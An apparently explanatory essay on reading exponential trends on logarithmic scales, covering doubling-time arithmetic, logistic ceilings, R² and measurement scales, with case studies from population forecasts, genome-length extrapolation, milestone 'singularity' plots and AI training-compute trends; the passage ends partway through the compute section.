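# Exponential growth on logarithmic scales and what it shows about AI progress

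## What a straight line on a logarithmic scale means

Exponential growth is growth by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Money at a fixed rate of interest grows this way, and a colony of bacteria does for a while if it has plenty of food. On an ordinary chart, the early part of the curve looks flat and the late part runs off the page, so people who study exponential growth usually use a logarithmic scale, on which it appears as a straight line. They have drawn such lines for genome size, computer speed and, in recent years, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and have extended some of them far into the past or future. How reliable an extension is depends partly on the quantity being measured and partly on arithmetic that is the same for every quantity.

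On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios. The distance from 1 to 10 is the same as the distance from 10 to 100, and the values 1, 2, 4 and 8 are evenly spaced. A value's position on the axis is its logarithm, the power to which a base (usually 10 or 2) must be raised to give that value. In base 2, the logarithm of 8 is 3. Zero can't appear on the axis because each equal step down divides the value by the same number, and repeatedly dividing a positive number never gives zero.

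### From the line to the doubling time

A quantity with starting value a and doubling time d (the time it takes to double) has, after a time t, the value

y = a · 2^(t/d).

Taking logarithms to base 2 on both sides gives

log₂ y = log₂ a + t/d,

which is the equation of a straight line. The line starts at height log₂ a and climbs 1/d doublings per unit of time. Its steepness gives the doubling time, and its straightness means that the doubling time stays the same from beginning to end.

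If a quantity rises from 10 to 320 in 30 months, it has grown by a factor of 32, or 2⁵. It has therefore doubled five times, and the doubling time d is 30/5 = 6 months. For any growth factor, the number of doublings is the factor's base-2 logarithm, which need not be a whole number. A tenfold rise is about 3.32 doublings, so if it takes 30 months, the doubling time is about 9 months.

Any two readings lie on a straight line, so two are not enough to tell whether growth between them was exponential. With more readings, each a little off, the usual way to fit a line is least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line. For example, readings of 10, 24, 36, 80, 150 and 340, taken six months apart, are 0, 1.26, 1.85, 3, 3.91 and 5.09 doublings above the first. Calculating the slope means multiplying each of these numbers of doublings by its reading's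 distance in months from the middle date (−15, −9, −3, 3, 9, 15), adding the products, and dividing by the sum of the squared distances. This gives 103.6/630, or 0.164 doublings a month, so the doubling time d is 6.1 months. Using only the first and last readings would give 5.9 months.

This calculation measures the gap between each reading and the line in logarithms, so a reading of 20 where the line has 10 counts as much as a reading of 320 where the line has 160. In a fit to the raw numbers, the second gap would count 256 times as much as the first, because it is 16 times as large and the gaps are squared.

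### Other curves on the same axis

Types of growth differ in how the doubling time changes. In exponential growth it stays constant, so a quantity that doubles once a century grows exponentially, although in everyday speech "exponential" means little more than "fast". A quantity that gains a million every day grows linearly, and each doubling takes longer than the last.

| Growth | Formula | Shape on a logarithmic scale | Doubling time |
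|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = b·t | Rises steeply, then flattens | Equal to the time already elapsed |
| Power law | y = b·tⁿ | Flattens, but less for large n | t·(2^(1/n) − 1), so it grows with elapsed time |
| Logistic | y = L/(1 + A·e^(−kt)) | Straight at first, then levels off at the ceiling L | Nearly constant at first, then ever longer |
| Exponential | y = a·2^(t/d) | Straight | Constant |
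| Super-exponential | for example y = K/(t₀ − t) | Bends upwards | Shrinks; in this example it is half the time left until t₀ |

Power laws are easy to mistake for exponentials. They curve on a logarithmic scale unless the time axis is logarithmic too, but the curve is slight over a period that is short compared with the time already elapsed. For example, t³, with t in years, takes 5.2 years to double from year 20 and 6.5 years from year 25, and a few noisy measurements would not be enough to distinguish that from a constant doubling time.

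Two super-exponential curves can behave very differently: 2^(t²) bends upwards forever but is finite at every date, whereas K/(t₀ − t) becomes infinite at t₀. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted a close variant of the second curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. It let the growth rate rise with the population, on the reasoning that people can communicate and form coalitions, so larger numbers might make life easier rather than harder. Least squares put the date of infinite population at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The estimates differed from the curve by about 7 percent (root mean square), and the paper pointed out that reaching that date meant extending a record of two millennia by only 4 percent.

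For the first day of 2026, their formula gives about 205 billion people. Chamie (2026), in *Planet Earth's Increasing Population of 8 Billion*, puts the actual figure for the year at 8.3 billion. Ortiz-Ospina (2026) reports in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* that the annual growth rate peaked at over 2 percent in 1963. By 2020 it was below 1 percent. Yet the population fell behind the fitted curve only around 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). In 1963 the formula implied growth of only about 1.55 percent a year, so the real population was still gaining on it. A change in the growth rate can therefore take decades to produce an error in the predicted total.

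Press accounts of the prediction tend to confuse the type of growth. *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (UA.News, 2026) describes the model as exponential. But an exponential curve is finite at every date, so one fitted in 1960 would not have given a doomsday date.

### Why early data cannot show a ceiling

Growth that uses up something finite has to slow down, and the standard curve for this is the logistic. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write it as

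y′ = k · (1 − y/L) · y,

where y′ is the speed of growth, L the ceiling and k the growth rate far below the ceiling. While y is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation is that of an exponential with doubling time 0.693/k.

One can work out how far the two curves drift apart. Let E be the pure exponential that the logistic follows at the beginning. Solving the equation gives a simple relation between them:

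1/y = 1/E + 1/L.

Multiply both sides by y and write f for y/L, the fraction of the ceiling reached so far. Then 1 = y/E + f, and so

y = (1 − f) · E.

A logistic curve that has reached a fraction f of its ceiling lies exactly a fraction f below the exponential. If a quantity now stands at 320, the exponential would be at 320.3 for a ceiling of 320,000 and at 323 for a ceiling of 32,000. Telling these ceilings apart would take readings accurate to better than 1 percent, even though they differ by a factor of ten. At a tenth of the ceiling, the curve is still only 0.15 of a doubling behind, or about four weeks if the doubling time is six months. At half the ceiling, it is one full doubling behind and has only one doubling left.

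In practice the problem is harder, because nobody knows E in advance. A line fitted to the readings tilts slightly to follow the bend, which makes the gap look smaller. The slowdown also may not be logistic. Sandberg and his co-authors construct a family of curves that are purely exponential up to half the ceiling and slow down only after that. For these curves, even unlimited perfect readings from below the halfway mark give no information about where the ceiling is.

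An S-curve fitted to early data tends to put the ceiling too low. The estimated ceiling drifts towards about twice the present level, and the estimated turning point lands close to the present date. A peer-reviewed forecast from July 2020, cited by Sandberg and colleagues, had COVID-19 peaking that October with 14.12 million infections in total. By the time they wrote, the count had reached at least ten times that number. They suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the turning point as a lower bound in most cases. Knowledge from outside the curve helps far more. For example, a disease cannot infect more people than there are in the population.

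A straight line on a logarithmic scale rules out only a ceiling close to the present level, and a ceiling estimated by fitting a curve to the data is poor evidence that growth will soon end. Arguing that growth will continue, or that it will soon end, requires evidence about the process behind it.

### What a high R² establishes

Charts of this kind often include R², which measures how closely the points follow the fitted line. It equals 1 minus a ratio, which is the sum of squared gaps between the points and the line divided by the sum of squared gaps between the points and their average. A value of 1 means every point lies on the line.

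When a straight line is fitted to logarithms, a high R² means that steady doubling accounts for nearly all the variation in the observed range, and that the fitted doubling time is a fair summary of that range. It is weak evidence that the doubling time was constant. For example, suppose a logistic curve has an initial doubling time of six months, and six noise-free readings are taken half a year apart, the last at half the ceiling. The curve has room for at most one more doubling, yet a straight line through the logarithms still has an R² of 0.99, with a doubling time of 7.3 months. R² is also 0.99 for yearly readings of t³ from year 5 to year 10, although the doubling time rises from 1.3 to 2.6 years. Almost any quantity that rises by a large factor without setbacks will have a similarly high R², because the total rise in its logarithm is much larger than the departure from a straight line.

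The pattern of the gaps is more informative than their size. In both examples the middle readings lie above the line and the outer ones below it, as they do whenever growth is slowing. Super-exponential growth produces the opposite pattern. Either pattern can be hard to see when the readings are few and noisy. In 1998 work that Sandberg and colleagues quote, Meade and Islam simulated data from known processes and found that goodness of fit alone was an inadequate guide to which process had produced them. The population curve of 1960 illustrates how close a fit can be, with a deviation of only 7 percent over two thousand years.

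### Exponential in which units?

All of this takes the numbers on the vertical axis for granted. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) sorts scales by how freely one can relabel their values without losing information, and three of its types matter for growth curves.

An ordinal scale gives only an order. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 8 to 9, and any other numbers that keep the order would work as well. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences mean equal amounts, but zero is arbitrary. One can multiply all values by a positive constant and add another constant, which is how Celsius becomes Fahrenheit. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" has a meaning. One can only multiply its values by a positive constant, as when converting inches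 to centimetres.

Stevens held that only ratio scales properly admit logarithms, and a small example shows why. Suppose a room's temperature goes from 10 to 20 to 40 to 80 degrees Celsius in equal steps of time. On a logarithmic scale, these readings form a straight line. In Fahrenheit they are 50, 68, 104 and 176, which grow by factors of 1.36, 1.53 and 1.69, so the line bends upwards. The same heating is "exponential" in Celsius and "super-exponential" in Fahrenheit, so the label depends on the unit and describes nothing about the room. Length is a ratio scale and doesn't have this problem, because converting inches to centimetres multiplies every value by 2.54, which moves the whole line up without changing its slope.

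An ordinal scale gives only the order of values, so a curve plotted on one shows only whether the quantity rose or fell. If y doubles every year, log₂ y grows linearly and 2^y grows super-exponentially, yet all three put the values in the same order. Any curve that keeps rising can be made straight, or bent either way, by relabelling its values without changing their order. Calling growth "exponential" is therefore a claim about a quantity in given units. The number of correct answers on a test is a ratio scale for correct answers, but it may be only an ordinal measure of skill, in which case the shape of its curve is little evidence of how skill has grown.

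The logarithmic interval scale is an intermediate case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes that Stevens added it later and that it also allows all values to be raised to a power. Straight lines on a logarithmic plot then stay straight, but their slope depends on the power chosen. For example, if the edge of a growing cube doubles every six months, its volume doubles every two months, and both rates correctly describe how fast the cube is growing.

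People disagree about how strictly to apply these rules. Hand's *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) sets out the principle behind them, which is to use only statistics that do not change when one legitimate set of units replaces another. Stevens conceded that psychologists routinely take averages on scales that are only ordinal, often with fruitful results. He saw no good purpose in banning the practice, but asked for caution in drawing conclusions. The same attitude seems reasonable for growth curves, provided the conclusion does not depend on the curve's shape, since an arbitrary choice of units can change that shape.

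Item response theory, a standard method in psychology, uses right and wrong answers to place test takers on a scale that is more informative than a ranking. In its simplest form, the chance that a test taker succeeds on an item is a logistic function of ability minus difficulty, 1/(1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty))). When the two are equal, the chance is 50 percent; one unit of extra ability raises it to 73 percent and two units to 88. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit a table of successes and failures. Many versions add a discrimination parameter for each item, which multiplies the difference and sets how sharply the success rate rises with ability. Because only the difference matters, adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so the zero is arbitrary and "twice the ability" has no meaning. The scale is at best an interval scale, and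 its spacing comes from the choice of the logistic function. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a curve of this type, with task length in place of difficulty, to find an AI system's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

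## The complexity of genomes and of history

Genome length is a count of base pairs, the paired chemical letters of DNA, so it is measured on a ratio scale. In *Life Before Earth*, Sharov and Gordon (2013) extrapolated the growth of genomes backwards and estimated that life began about 9.7 billion years ago, more than 5 billion years before the Earth formed.

### Genome length and the age of life

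The total amount of DNA in a cell is a poor guide to how complex an organism is. Some single-celled organisms have far more DNA than human cells do, because genomes contain long repeated stretches and spare copies. Sharov and Gordon therefore count only DNA that has a function and does not duplicate other DNA in the same genome. They plot this length for prokaryotes (cells without a nucleus, such as bacteria), eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), worms, fish and mammals against the date each group appeared. The oldest point is a bacterial genome of about 500,000 base pairs from roughly 3.5 billion years ago. On a logarithmic scale, the points lie close to a straight line, which corresponds to a doubling time of 376 million years.

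We can roughly repeat the extrapolation by hand. Since 500,000 is about 2^18.9, growth from a single base pair to a bacterial genome takes 18.9 doublings, or 7.1 billion years. Adding the 3.5 billion years since then gives 10.6 billion. The regression gives 9.7 ± 2.5 billion. Because the Earth is only about 4.5 billion years old, Sharov and Gordon infer that life started elsewhere and arrived here as bacterial spores.

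The data cover 3.5 billion years, or about 9 doublings, and the remaining 19 doublings are extrapolation. The 1960 population curve had gone badly wrong by the time it was extended by 4 percent of the length of its record. This extrapolation is more than one and a half times as long as the record it is based on.

The date also depends on how long the first genome is assumed to have been. Sharov and Gordon assume one base pair, where the logarithm is zero. If life started with something longer, every doubling of the starting length makes it 376 million years younger. A start at 1,000 base pairs, about the length of a gene, would put the origin of life 6 billion years ago, and a start at about 15,000 would put it at the time the Earth formed. Sharov and Gordon defend the shorter start by arguing that free nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, would have been too rare on a lifeless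 planet to keep long chains copying themselves. They suggest that heredity began with single small molecules that attached to oil droplets in water and changed the surface so that more of their kind could attach. This hypothesis may be right, but the date can be no more certain than the hypothesis.

### Sparse data and uncertain dates

In *Life After Earth*, Marzban, Viswanathan and Yurtsever (2013) raise several objections. There is very little data for roughly the first 2 billion years of the Earth's history. Nobody has a genome from that time, so the oldest point uses the smallest genome of any prokaryote alive today, and the date when genomes first reached that size is conjecture. Growth rates may also have been very different then.

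They also object to leaving out non-coding DNA, which carries no instructions for building proteins but may regulate the genes that do. Sharov and Gordon knew of findings that much of the non-coding DNA in humans has some function, but left the correction to later work. Its effect on the estimated date of life's origin depends on which organisms' genome lengths it increases most. Multiplying every length by ten would raise the whole line and move the date back 1.25 billion years. If the correction is larger for mammals than for bacteria, which seems likely, it makes the line steeper and the date more recent.

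The most technical objection concerns errors in the dates. Ordinary least squares allows for errors in the vertical direction only. Errors in the dates spread the points sideways without changing their heights, which flattens the fitted line, and a flatter line has to go further back before it reaches one base pair. In the model that Marzban and colleagues use, the fitted slope equals the true slope divided by

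λ = 1 + σ_w²/σ_b²,

where σ_w is the typical error of a date and σ_b is the spread of the true dates. They estimate these at 0.5 and 1.36 billion years, which makes λ about 1.14. The true line would then be 14 percent steeper than the fitted one.

This correction is smaller than the paper's conclusion suggests. Marzban and colleagues' uncorrected line reaches one base pair about 9.5 billion years ago, and they report that λ would have to be about 2.7 to move that date to 4.5 billion. These two figures are enough to calculate the date for any other λ. At λ = 1.14 it is about 8.5 billion years ago, and even a typical dating error of a billion years (λ = 1.54) leaves it at 6.7 billion. Reaching 4.5 billion would require errors of about 1.8 billion years, more than the spread of the dates themselves.

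Their claim that the data allow life to have begun on Earth is based on a 95 percent prediction interval around the line. Without dating errors, the lower end of the interval is about 7 billion years ago. With λ at 1.14, or even at 1.1, the interval includes 4.5 billion. This is a big change for a small correction, and it seems to come from the formula for the interval. The term meant to represent dating errors is proportional to σ_b², the spread of the true dates, so it would not vanish even if every date were exact. The bias they describe is real, but on these numbers it does not make the origin of life recent enough to have happened on Earth. The lack of early data is a more serious problem for Sharov and Gordon, since both calculations depend on the line staying straight through a period from which there are no genomes.

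### The argument for a steady rate

Sharov and Gordon give three reasons why the complexity of genomes should grow exponentially. First, genes help one another. For example, a mutation that improves DNA copying benefits every gene in the genome. Second, new genes usually arise from copies of old ones, so a larger genome has more raw material for them. Third, a more complex body has more kinds of cells and tissues in which a new gene can be useful.

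All of this makes larger genomes grow faster, but it does not keep the doubling time constant. Better DNA copying, one of their examples, should shorten it.

Sharov and Gordon argue that a steady rate is compatible with punctuated equilibrium, the view of some biologists that evolution proceeds in short bursts between long periods of stability. They say that the bursts mostly rearrange existing mechanisms or reflect the spread of existing species, and that molecular changes continue unseen during the quiet periods. The bursts also last millions of years while the line covers billions, so they should average out. This is a reasonable defence of the line where there are data, but it helps much less for the time before the first bacteria, because the average rate in that period is itself in doubt.

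Using the largest known genomes, Sharov and Gordon estimate a doubling time of 756 million years for bacteria and 1,080 million for archaea, another group of cells without a nucleus, compared with 376 million for eukaryotes. These slower rates are arguably the better guide for the extrapolation, since it covers a time before there were eukaryotes. Sharov and Gordon mention the slower rates as a reason to push the origin of life back towards the beginning of the universe. But at the bacterial rate, 18.9 doublings take 14.3 billion years, which would put the origin of life 17.8 billion years ago, some 4 billion years before the Big Bang.

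They find much faster growth beyond the genome. Brain size in the human lineage doubled about every 3.2 million years, roughly 100 times as fast as genome complexity. The number of Chinese characters grew from about 2,500 to 47,000 in 3,200 years, doubling about every 800 years, and the number of scientific publications doubled every 15 years between 1900 and 1960. They attribute this acceleration to new ways of storing and passing on information. Copying DNA or RNA from a template was another such way, and on their account it appeared during the extrapolated period. They conclude that evolution was slower still before then, which would make life even older. But the biologists Koonin and Galperin, whom they cite, suggested that early evolution was unusually fast because there was no competition.

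Fitting 18.9 doublings into the billion years between the formation of the Earth and the first bacteria would require a doubling time of about 53 million years, a seventh of the fitted value. That may be too fast, but the straight line is weak evidence against it, because Sharov and Gordon already accept doubling times that differ threefold between groups of organisms and a hundredfold between genomes and brains.

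### Milestones on a log-log plot

A mouse is as complex as a human by Sharov and Gordon's measure, so they switch to brains, characters and publications for later periods. Other authors have tried to cover all of history with a single quantity, the time between successive important events.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil published the best-known plots of this kind in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), under the title "Countdown to Singularity". In the log-log versions, the horizontal axis shows how long ago an event happened and the vertical axis shows how much time passed before the next one, both on logarithmic scales. An event a billion years ago that was followed by another 500 million years later appears near the top left, and an event 100 years ago that was followed by another 50 years later appears near the bottom right. The points fall close to a straight line from the formation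 of the galaxy to the twentieth century.

Kurzweil called this acceleration exponential. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, pointed out that it is faster than that, because the gap between events shrinks in proportion to the time that remains until some fixed date. Korotayev turned the gaps into rates by dividing one year by each gap, and for one of Kurzweil's lists he obtained

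events per year = 2.054/(2029 − t),

with t as the calendar year and an R² of 0.999. The formula gives about one event per thousand years around the year 29 and one per century around 1829. In 2029 it becomes infinite, and mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Kurzweil himself used the word for a transformation of human life by technology, which he expected around 2045. A separate list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov gives a very similar formula with a singularity in 2027.

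Korotayev thinks the date more likely marks an inflection point, after which the pace of change will slow down, and he does not expect anything to become infinite. He also notes that it is close to the date von Foerster and his co-authors calculated for infinite population. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Physical modelling of global macrosystems evolution*, warn against treating the two as one process. The number of people itself becomes infinite in the population formula, whereas only the rate follows that curve in the milestone formula, and the total number of milestones grows far more slowly, like a logarithm.

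### Turning milestones into amounts of complexity

The list behind Korotayev's formula came from Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. Theodore Modis, a forecaster, wanted to measure how complexity has grown since the Big Bang and had no direct way of doing so. He defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. His reasoning was that a larger change is more important, and so is one after which the system survives unchanged for longer. He then assumed that all the milestones on his list were about equally important. If that importance is I, and ΔT is the time until the next milestone, the added complexity is

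ΔC = I/ΔT.

In Modis's formula, a milestone's complexity is inversely proportional to the time until the next milestone, regardless of what the milestone is. A milestone followed by another after 50 years counts for a million times as much complexity as one followed by another after 50 million years.

He collected 302 milestones from 13 lists, including Carl Sagan's *Cosmic Calendar*, lists from the American Museum of Natural History and the Encyclopaedia Britannica, and one of his own. He sorted the dates into time buckets that get wider further back, choosing the widths so that each bucket held one cluster of dates. The clusters gave him 28 "canonical" milestones. He plotted ΔC against milestone number instead of time, because recent milestones crowd together too closely for an exponential or logistic function of time to fit. On a logarithmic scale, the points lay roughly on a straight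 line. He fitted both an exponential and the bell-shaped derivative of a logistic curve, and the two gave opposite forecasts.

| | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| χ², with degrees of freedom | 28.3, with 25 | 20.2, with 24 |
| Confidence level | 30% | 70% |
| Time to the next milestone | 13.4 years | 38 years |
| Gaps after that | 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years | 45, 69 and 124 years |

χ² is the sum of the squared distances between the points and the curve, with each distance measured in units of that point's estimated error. The confidence level is the chance of a fit at least this poor if the curve is correct, and it isn't small enough to rule out either curve. In the exponential forecast, each gap is a little less than half the one before, and the future gaps add up to about 25 years. Modis found it absurd that all remaining change should fit into that time, and he preferred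 the logistic curve. According to that curve, complexity was growing fastest around 1990. He inferred from the curve's symmetry that the universe is about halfway through its life.

A drop of 8.1 in χ² for one extra constant would normally be good evidence for the logistic curve, but here the two curves differ substantially only near the end. If both start out together, Modis's fitted constants put the logistic 4 percent below the exponential five milestones before the logistic's midpoint, 17 percent below it three milestones before, and 75 percent below it at the midpoint. The last few milestones therefore determine which curve fits better, and these are the weakest data. Only Sagan's list and Modis's own cover the twentieth century, and Modis had to assign an arbitrary error to the milestones of the last 100 years. The midpoint falls at milestone 27.89, at the end of the data, which is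 where a logistic fit to an early stretch of growth tends to put it anyway.

Two decades later, Modis checked the forecasts in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*. Counted from the last milestone on the list, around 1995, the exponential curve put the next three in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and the whole infinite series would have ended by about 2020. Modis saw no milestones in those years, which counts against the exponential forecast, although identifying a milestone is a matter of judgment. The logistic curve put the next milestone at about 2033, and Modis thought it might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) already counts AI as a milestone, about as important as the Internet. It uses a shorter list, which starts with the domestication of fire, and expects the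 next milestone around 2050 to 2052. Modis (2026) again fits the crowding of events with the derivative of a logistic curve and suggests that the rise in novelty may soon begin to slow.

### How the choice of events can produce the line

Both Kurzweil's plot and Modis's depend entirely on the dates in a list, so it matters how people choose what goes into one. Suppose a list holds events with density c/t, where t is the time before the present and c is a constant. A short stretch of time dt then contains c·dt/t events, and the number of events between t₁ and an earlier time t₂ is

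N = c · ln(t₂/t₁).

Such a list has as many entries between 1,000 and 10,000 years ago as between 100 million and a billion years ago. For the next event to turn up, the gap g has to be long enough for the expected number of events in it, c·g/t, to reach about 1. So

g ≈ t/c, and log g ≈ log t − log c.

This is a straight line of slope 1 on a log-log plot, and c affects only its height. For small c the average gap is closer to t/(c + 1), but that is still a fixed fraction of t.

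The density of the list is the rate r(t) at which important events happened times the share p(t) of them that the compiler included. The plot shows only that r·p = c/t. If compilers include the same share of events from every period, then r is proportional to 1/t and change did speed up. But the plot would look the same if important events happened at a constant rate and compilers included a share proportional to 1/t, or if the truth were any mixture of the two.

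The second case could come about because recent events are better recorded and readers care more about them. Someone who has to tell the history of everything in about 30 entries might pick three from the last century, three from the rest of the last thousand years, three from the rest of the last ten thousand, and so on. Three entries per power of ten makes c equal to 3/ln 10, or 1.3. Modis's 28 milestones cover about nine and a half powers of ten, or almost exactly three per power.

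Modis's exponential curve is the same line in another form. When the density is c/t, each milestone is on average closer to the present than the one before by a factor of e^(1/c). The gaps shrink by the same factor, so I/ΔT grows exponentially with the milestone number, at a rate of 1/c. He fitted a rate of 0.7554 per milestone, which again makes c about 1.3.

Korotayev's R² of 0.999 does not help us choose between the explanations. Events scattered at random with density c/t over nine powers of ten should give a log-log plot with an R² of about 0.97, because the gap between events is usually within a factor of a few of a fixed fraction of t, while t varies by a factor of a billion. Modis's buckets, with one cluster in each, make the spacing more regular than random, which raises R² further.

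The estimated date of the singularity depends on very few events. Moving it by 30 years changes the interval between a milestone 10,000 years ago and the singularity by only 0.3 percent, so the older milestones can't determine the date precisely. The last three milestones on Modis's list were about 100, 50 and 5 years before 2000, with gaps of 50 and 45 years. If each gap is dated by its first event, Korotayev's formula gives a singularity date of 2003 from the first gap and 2042 from the second.

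Future lists of milestones would show whether the acceleration was real or a result of selection. In the year 3000, the same three milestones will be 1,100, 1,050 and 1,005 years old. The gaps between them will still be 50 and 45 years, but a line of slope 1 measured from the year 3000 would require gaps of several hundred years. If change really sped up towards a peak around now, these milestones will still look unusually close together. If selection produced the line, historians will probably have merged them into one entry and added milestones from the centuries after 2000.

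### Do independent lists agree?

Supporters of these curves reply that different people's lists give much the same result. Modis found good agreement among his 13 sets. One of his reviewers pointed him to 13 evolutionary transitions that Richard Coren had chosen for a book, and a logistic fit to those put the midpoint around 1860, fairly near Modis's 1990. Panov's list and Modis's lead to singularities only two years apart. This agreement does make it unlikely that the line is a quirk of one author.

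But agreement among the lists is poor evidence against a bias that all their authors share. They all live in the present and know more about the last thousand years than about any earlier thousand. Combining many lists averages out the random differences in p(t) but not the trend that the lists share.

The lists are also not fully independent. Modis says the other 12 influenced his own to some extent. He supplied the exact dates for several of them and scaled all 13 to give equal total complexity over the same periods, which removes some of the differences between them. Kurzweil's clearest plot uses Modis's milestones, so it adds no independent evidence.

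The individual lists largely reflect their compilers' interests. A University of Arizona timeline of life on Earth has 16 entries down to early humans 2 million years ago, followed by one for "Us". The Britannica list has nothing between the appearance of modern humans 100,000 years ago and the present. Neither shows any acceleration during human history, presumably because neither compiler set out to cover that period. The physicists John Barrow and Joseph Silk, writing about the structure of the early universe, list five events in its first 5 billion years, where Sagan has two.

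Sagan's calendar compresses 15 billion years into one, so each calendar second represents about 476 years. The last eleven entries on his list, from the first dynasties of Sumer to space exploration, are all 400 or 500 years apart, or about one per calendar second. The pace of change on this list is therefore constant for the last 4,800 years. Modis noticed the problem and remarked that the time buckets seemed to drive Sagan's choices.

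A better test would use records that include every event of some kind under a fixed rule. Patent records come fairly close. Bellina and colleagues report that the number of US patents has grown exponentially since about 1860, with no hyperbolic acceleration. This is limited evidence, because most patents are minor and a patent is hardly comparable to the origin of language. Still, the patent series is the best documented in their paper, and it lacks the pattern that the milestone lists show.

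Bellina and colleagues also propose a mechanism that could produce real acceleration. In their model, new things arise as combinations of existing ones. M elements can form 2^M − 1 combinations, so if a fixed share of these succeed, each new element roughly doubles the rate at which further ones appear. Solving the equation gives a rate proportional to 1/(t₀ − t), as in Korotayev's formula. The model becomes infinite only if M is treated as continuous, and it stays finite at every date if M grows in discrete steps. They know of no specific mechanism behind the milestones, and they choose different combinations to count for each application, allowing all sizes for milestones but only pairs for population. The model shows that hyperbolic acceleration is possible, but it depends on the same lists for evidence that the acceleration happened.

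### One exponential for early and late epochs

Börje Ekstig studied the growth of complexity in a paper for the collection *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (Vidal, 2009). He compared how long ago traits such as the backbone, lungs, spoken language and arithmetic first appeared with the age at which a person acquires them today. With both times on logarithmic scales, the traits fall near a straight line. He then assumed that a trait is as complex in a modern child as it was when it first arose. Any curve for the growth of complexity in evolution then implies a curve for its growth in a single person, which can be checked for whether it is believable.

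No single exponential passed this test. If complexity grows by a factor of 1.0000001 a year (a doubling time of about 7 million years), a baby already has 90 percent of maximum complexity at birth. If the yearly factor is 1.0002 (a doubling time of about 3,500 years), complexity hardly increases in the first half of embryonic development. Ekstig got a plausible result only by raising the factor in steps from the lower value in early epochs to the higher one in the last 400 years. A double exponential, in which the exponent grows exponentially, also failed, but a sum of two exponentials did rather well.

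Ekstig acknowledges that complexity cannot be measured and that he relied on his "subjective judgment" of what looks realistic, so this is weak evidence on its own. His traits are another selected list, confined to the human lineage. He also observes that if time is plotted on a logarithmic axis running back from the present, a straight line will bend as the present moves on unless the points also shift on the other axis. He attributes this shift to the stages of development gradually getting shorter, but admits there is little direct evidence of this for bodily traits.

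The finding agrees with Sharov and Gordon's estimates, in which doubling times fall from hundreds of millions of years for genomes to a few million for brains and a few decades or less for science and patents. These doubling times are for different quantities, however. The finding also makes a single law for all of cosmic history less plausible. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, now distinguishes two patterns of growth, one of which covers the first few billion years after the Big Bang, when development was slowing down.

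## Computing power and chess ratings

We can count the transistors on a chip or the arithmetic operations a computer performs, whereas nobody has found a unit for the complexity of history. Both counts are on a ratio scale, so a straight line on a logarithmic scale does mean exponential growth. The doubling time still depends on which chips or AI systems one plots.

### From Moore's law to training compute

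Moore's law is the prediction by Gordon Moore, a former head of Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, or grow by about 40 percent a year. Smaller transistors are also faster and cheaper. Farmer and Lafond (2015) point out in *How predictable is technological progress?* that people therefore apply the law to other quantities, such as computing speed, which they take to double every 18 months. Farmer and Lafond add that studies of computers over longer periods found super-exponential growth, so a constant doubling time may be a good approximation only for 50 years or less.

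In AI, the usual quantity is training compute, the total number of additions and multiplications used to train a model. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) plotted it for a set of well-known systems, from the image-recognition network AlexNet (2012) to the Go program AlphaGo Zero (2017). Training compute grew 300,000-fold between the two, doubling every 3.4 months. Moore's law would have given only a 7-fold increase, according to the post. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes an earlier version of the post, which gave the figure as 12-fold because OpenAI had taken Moore's law to mean doubling every 18 months.

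OpenAI's analysts estimated training compute in two ways. If a paper described the network in enough detail, they counted the operations for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples and passes. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation, usually 33 percent. For AlexNet, which trained on two graphics chips rated at 1.58 trillion operations a second for about five and a half days, the second method gives 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. (A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or about 10^20 operations.) Counting operations gives 0.0054. The analysts aimed to be right within a factor of 2 or 3. An error of a factor of 3 is only 1.6 doublings, compared with 18 doublings for the whole rise.

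The choice of systems was a bigger problem. OpenAI had picked well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time, and the last points on the chart were extremely expensive projects. Carey (2018) argued within two months that experiments growing at this rate would soon become unaffordable. OpenAI had warned that past trends could not show how long the growth would last, but it also thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the growth would end soon. GPT-3, a language model and the largest model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero had 31 months earlier. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have grown more than 500-fold in that time.

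### How the choice of models changes the doubling time

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collects 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022 and fits lines to many subsets of them. In the table, "All" excludes a few systems with unusually low compute.

| Period | Models | Number | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2009 | All | 19 | 21.3 months |
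| 2010 to 2022 | All | 98 | 5.6 months |
| 2012 to 2022 | All | 91 | 5.7 months |
| September 2012 to December 2017 | All | 31 | 3.7 months |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | All | 62 | 4.5 months |
| September 2015 to December 2017 | Large-scale | 7 | 3.0 months |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | Large-scale | 15 | 8.7 months |

Starting the data in 2012 instead of 2010 makes almost no difference to the doubling time, but the end date matters much more. If the data stop in December 2017, about where OpenAI's did, the doubling time is 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure. Extending the data to 2022 lengthens it to 5.7 months.

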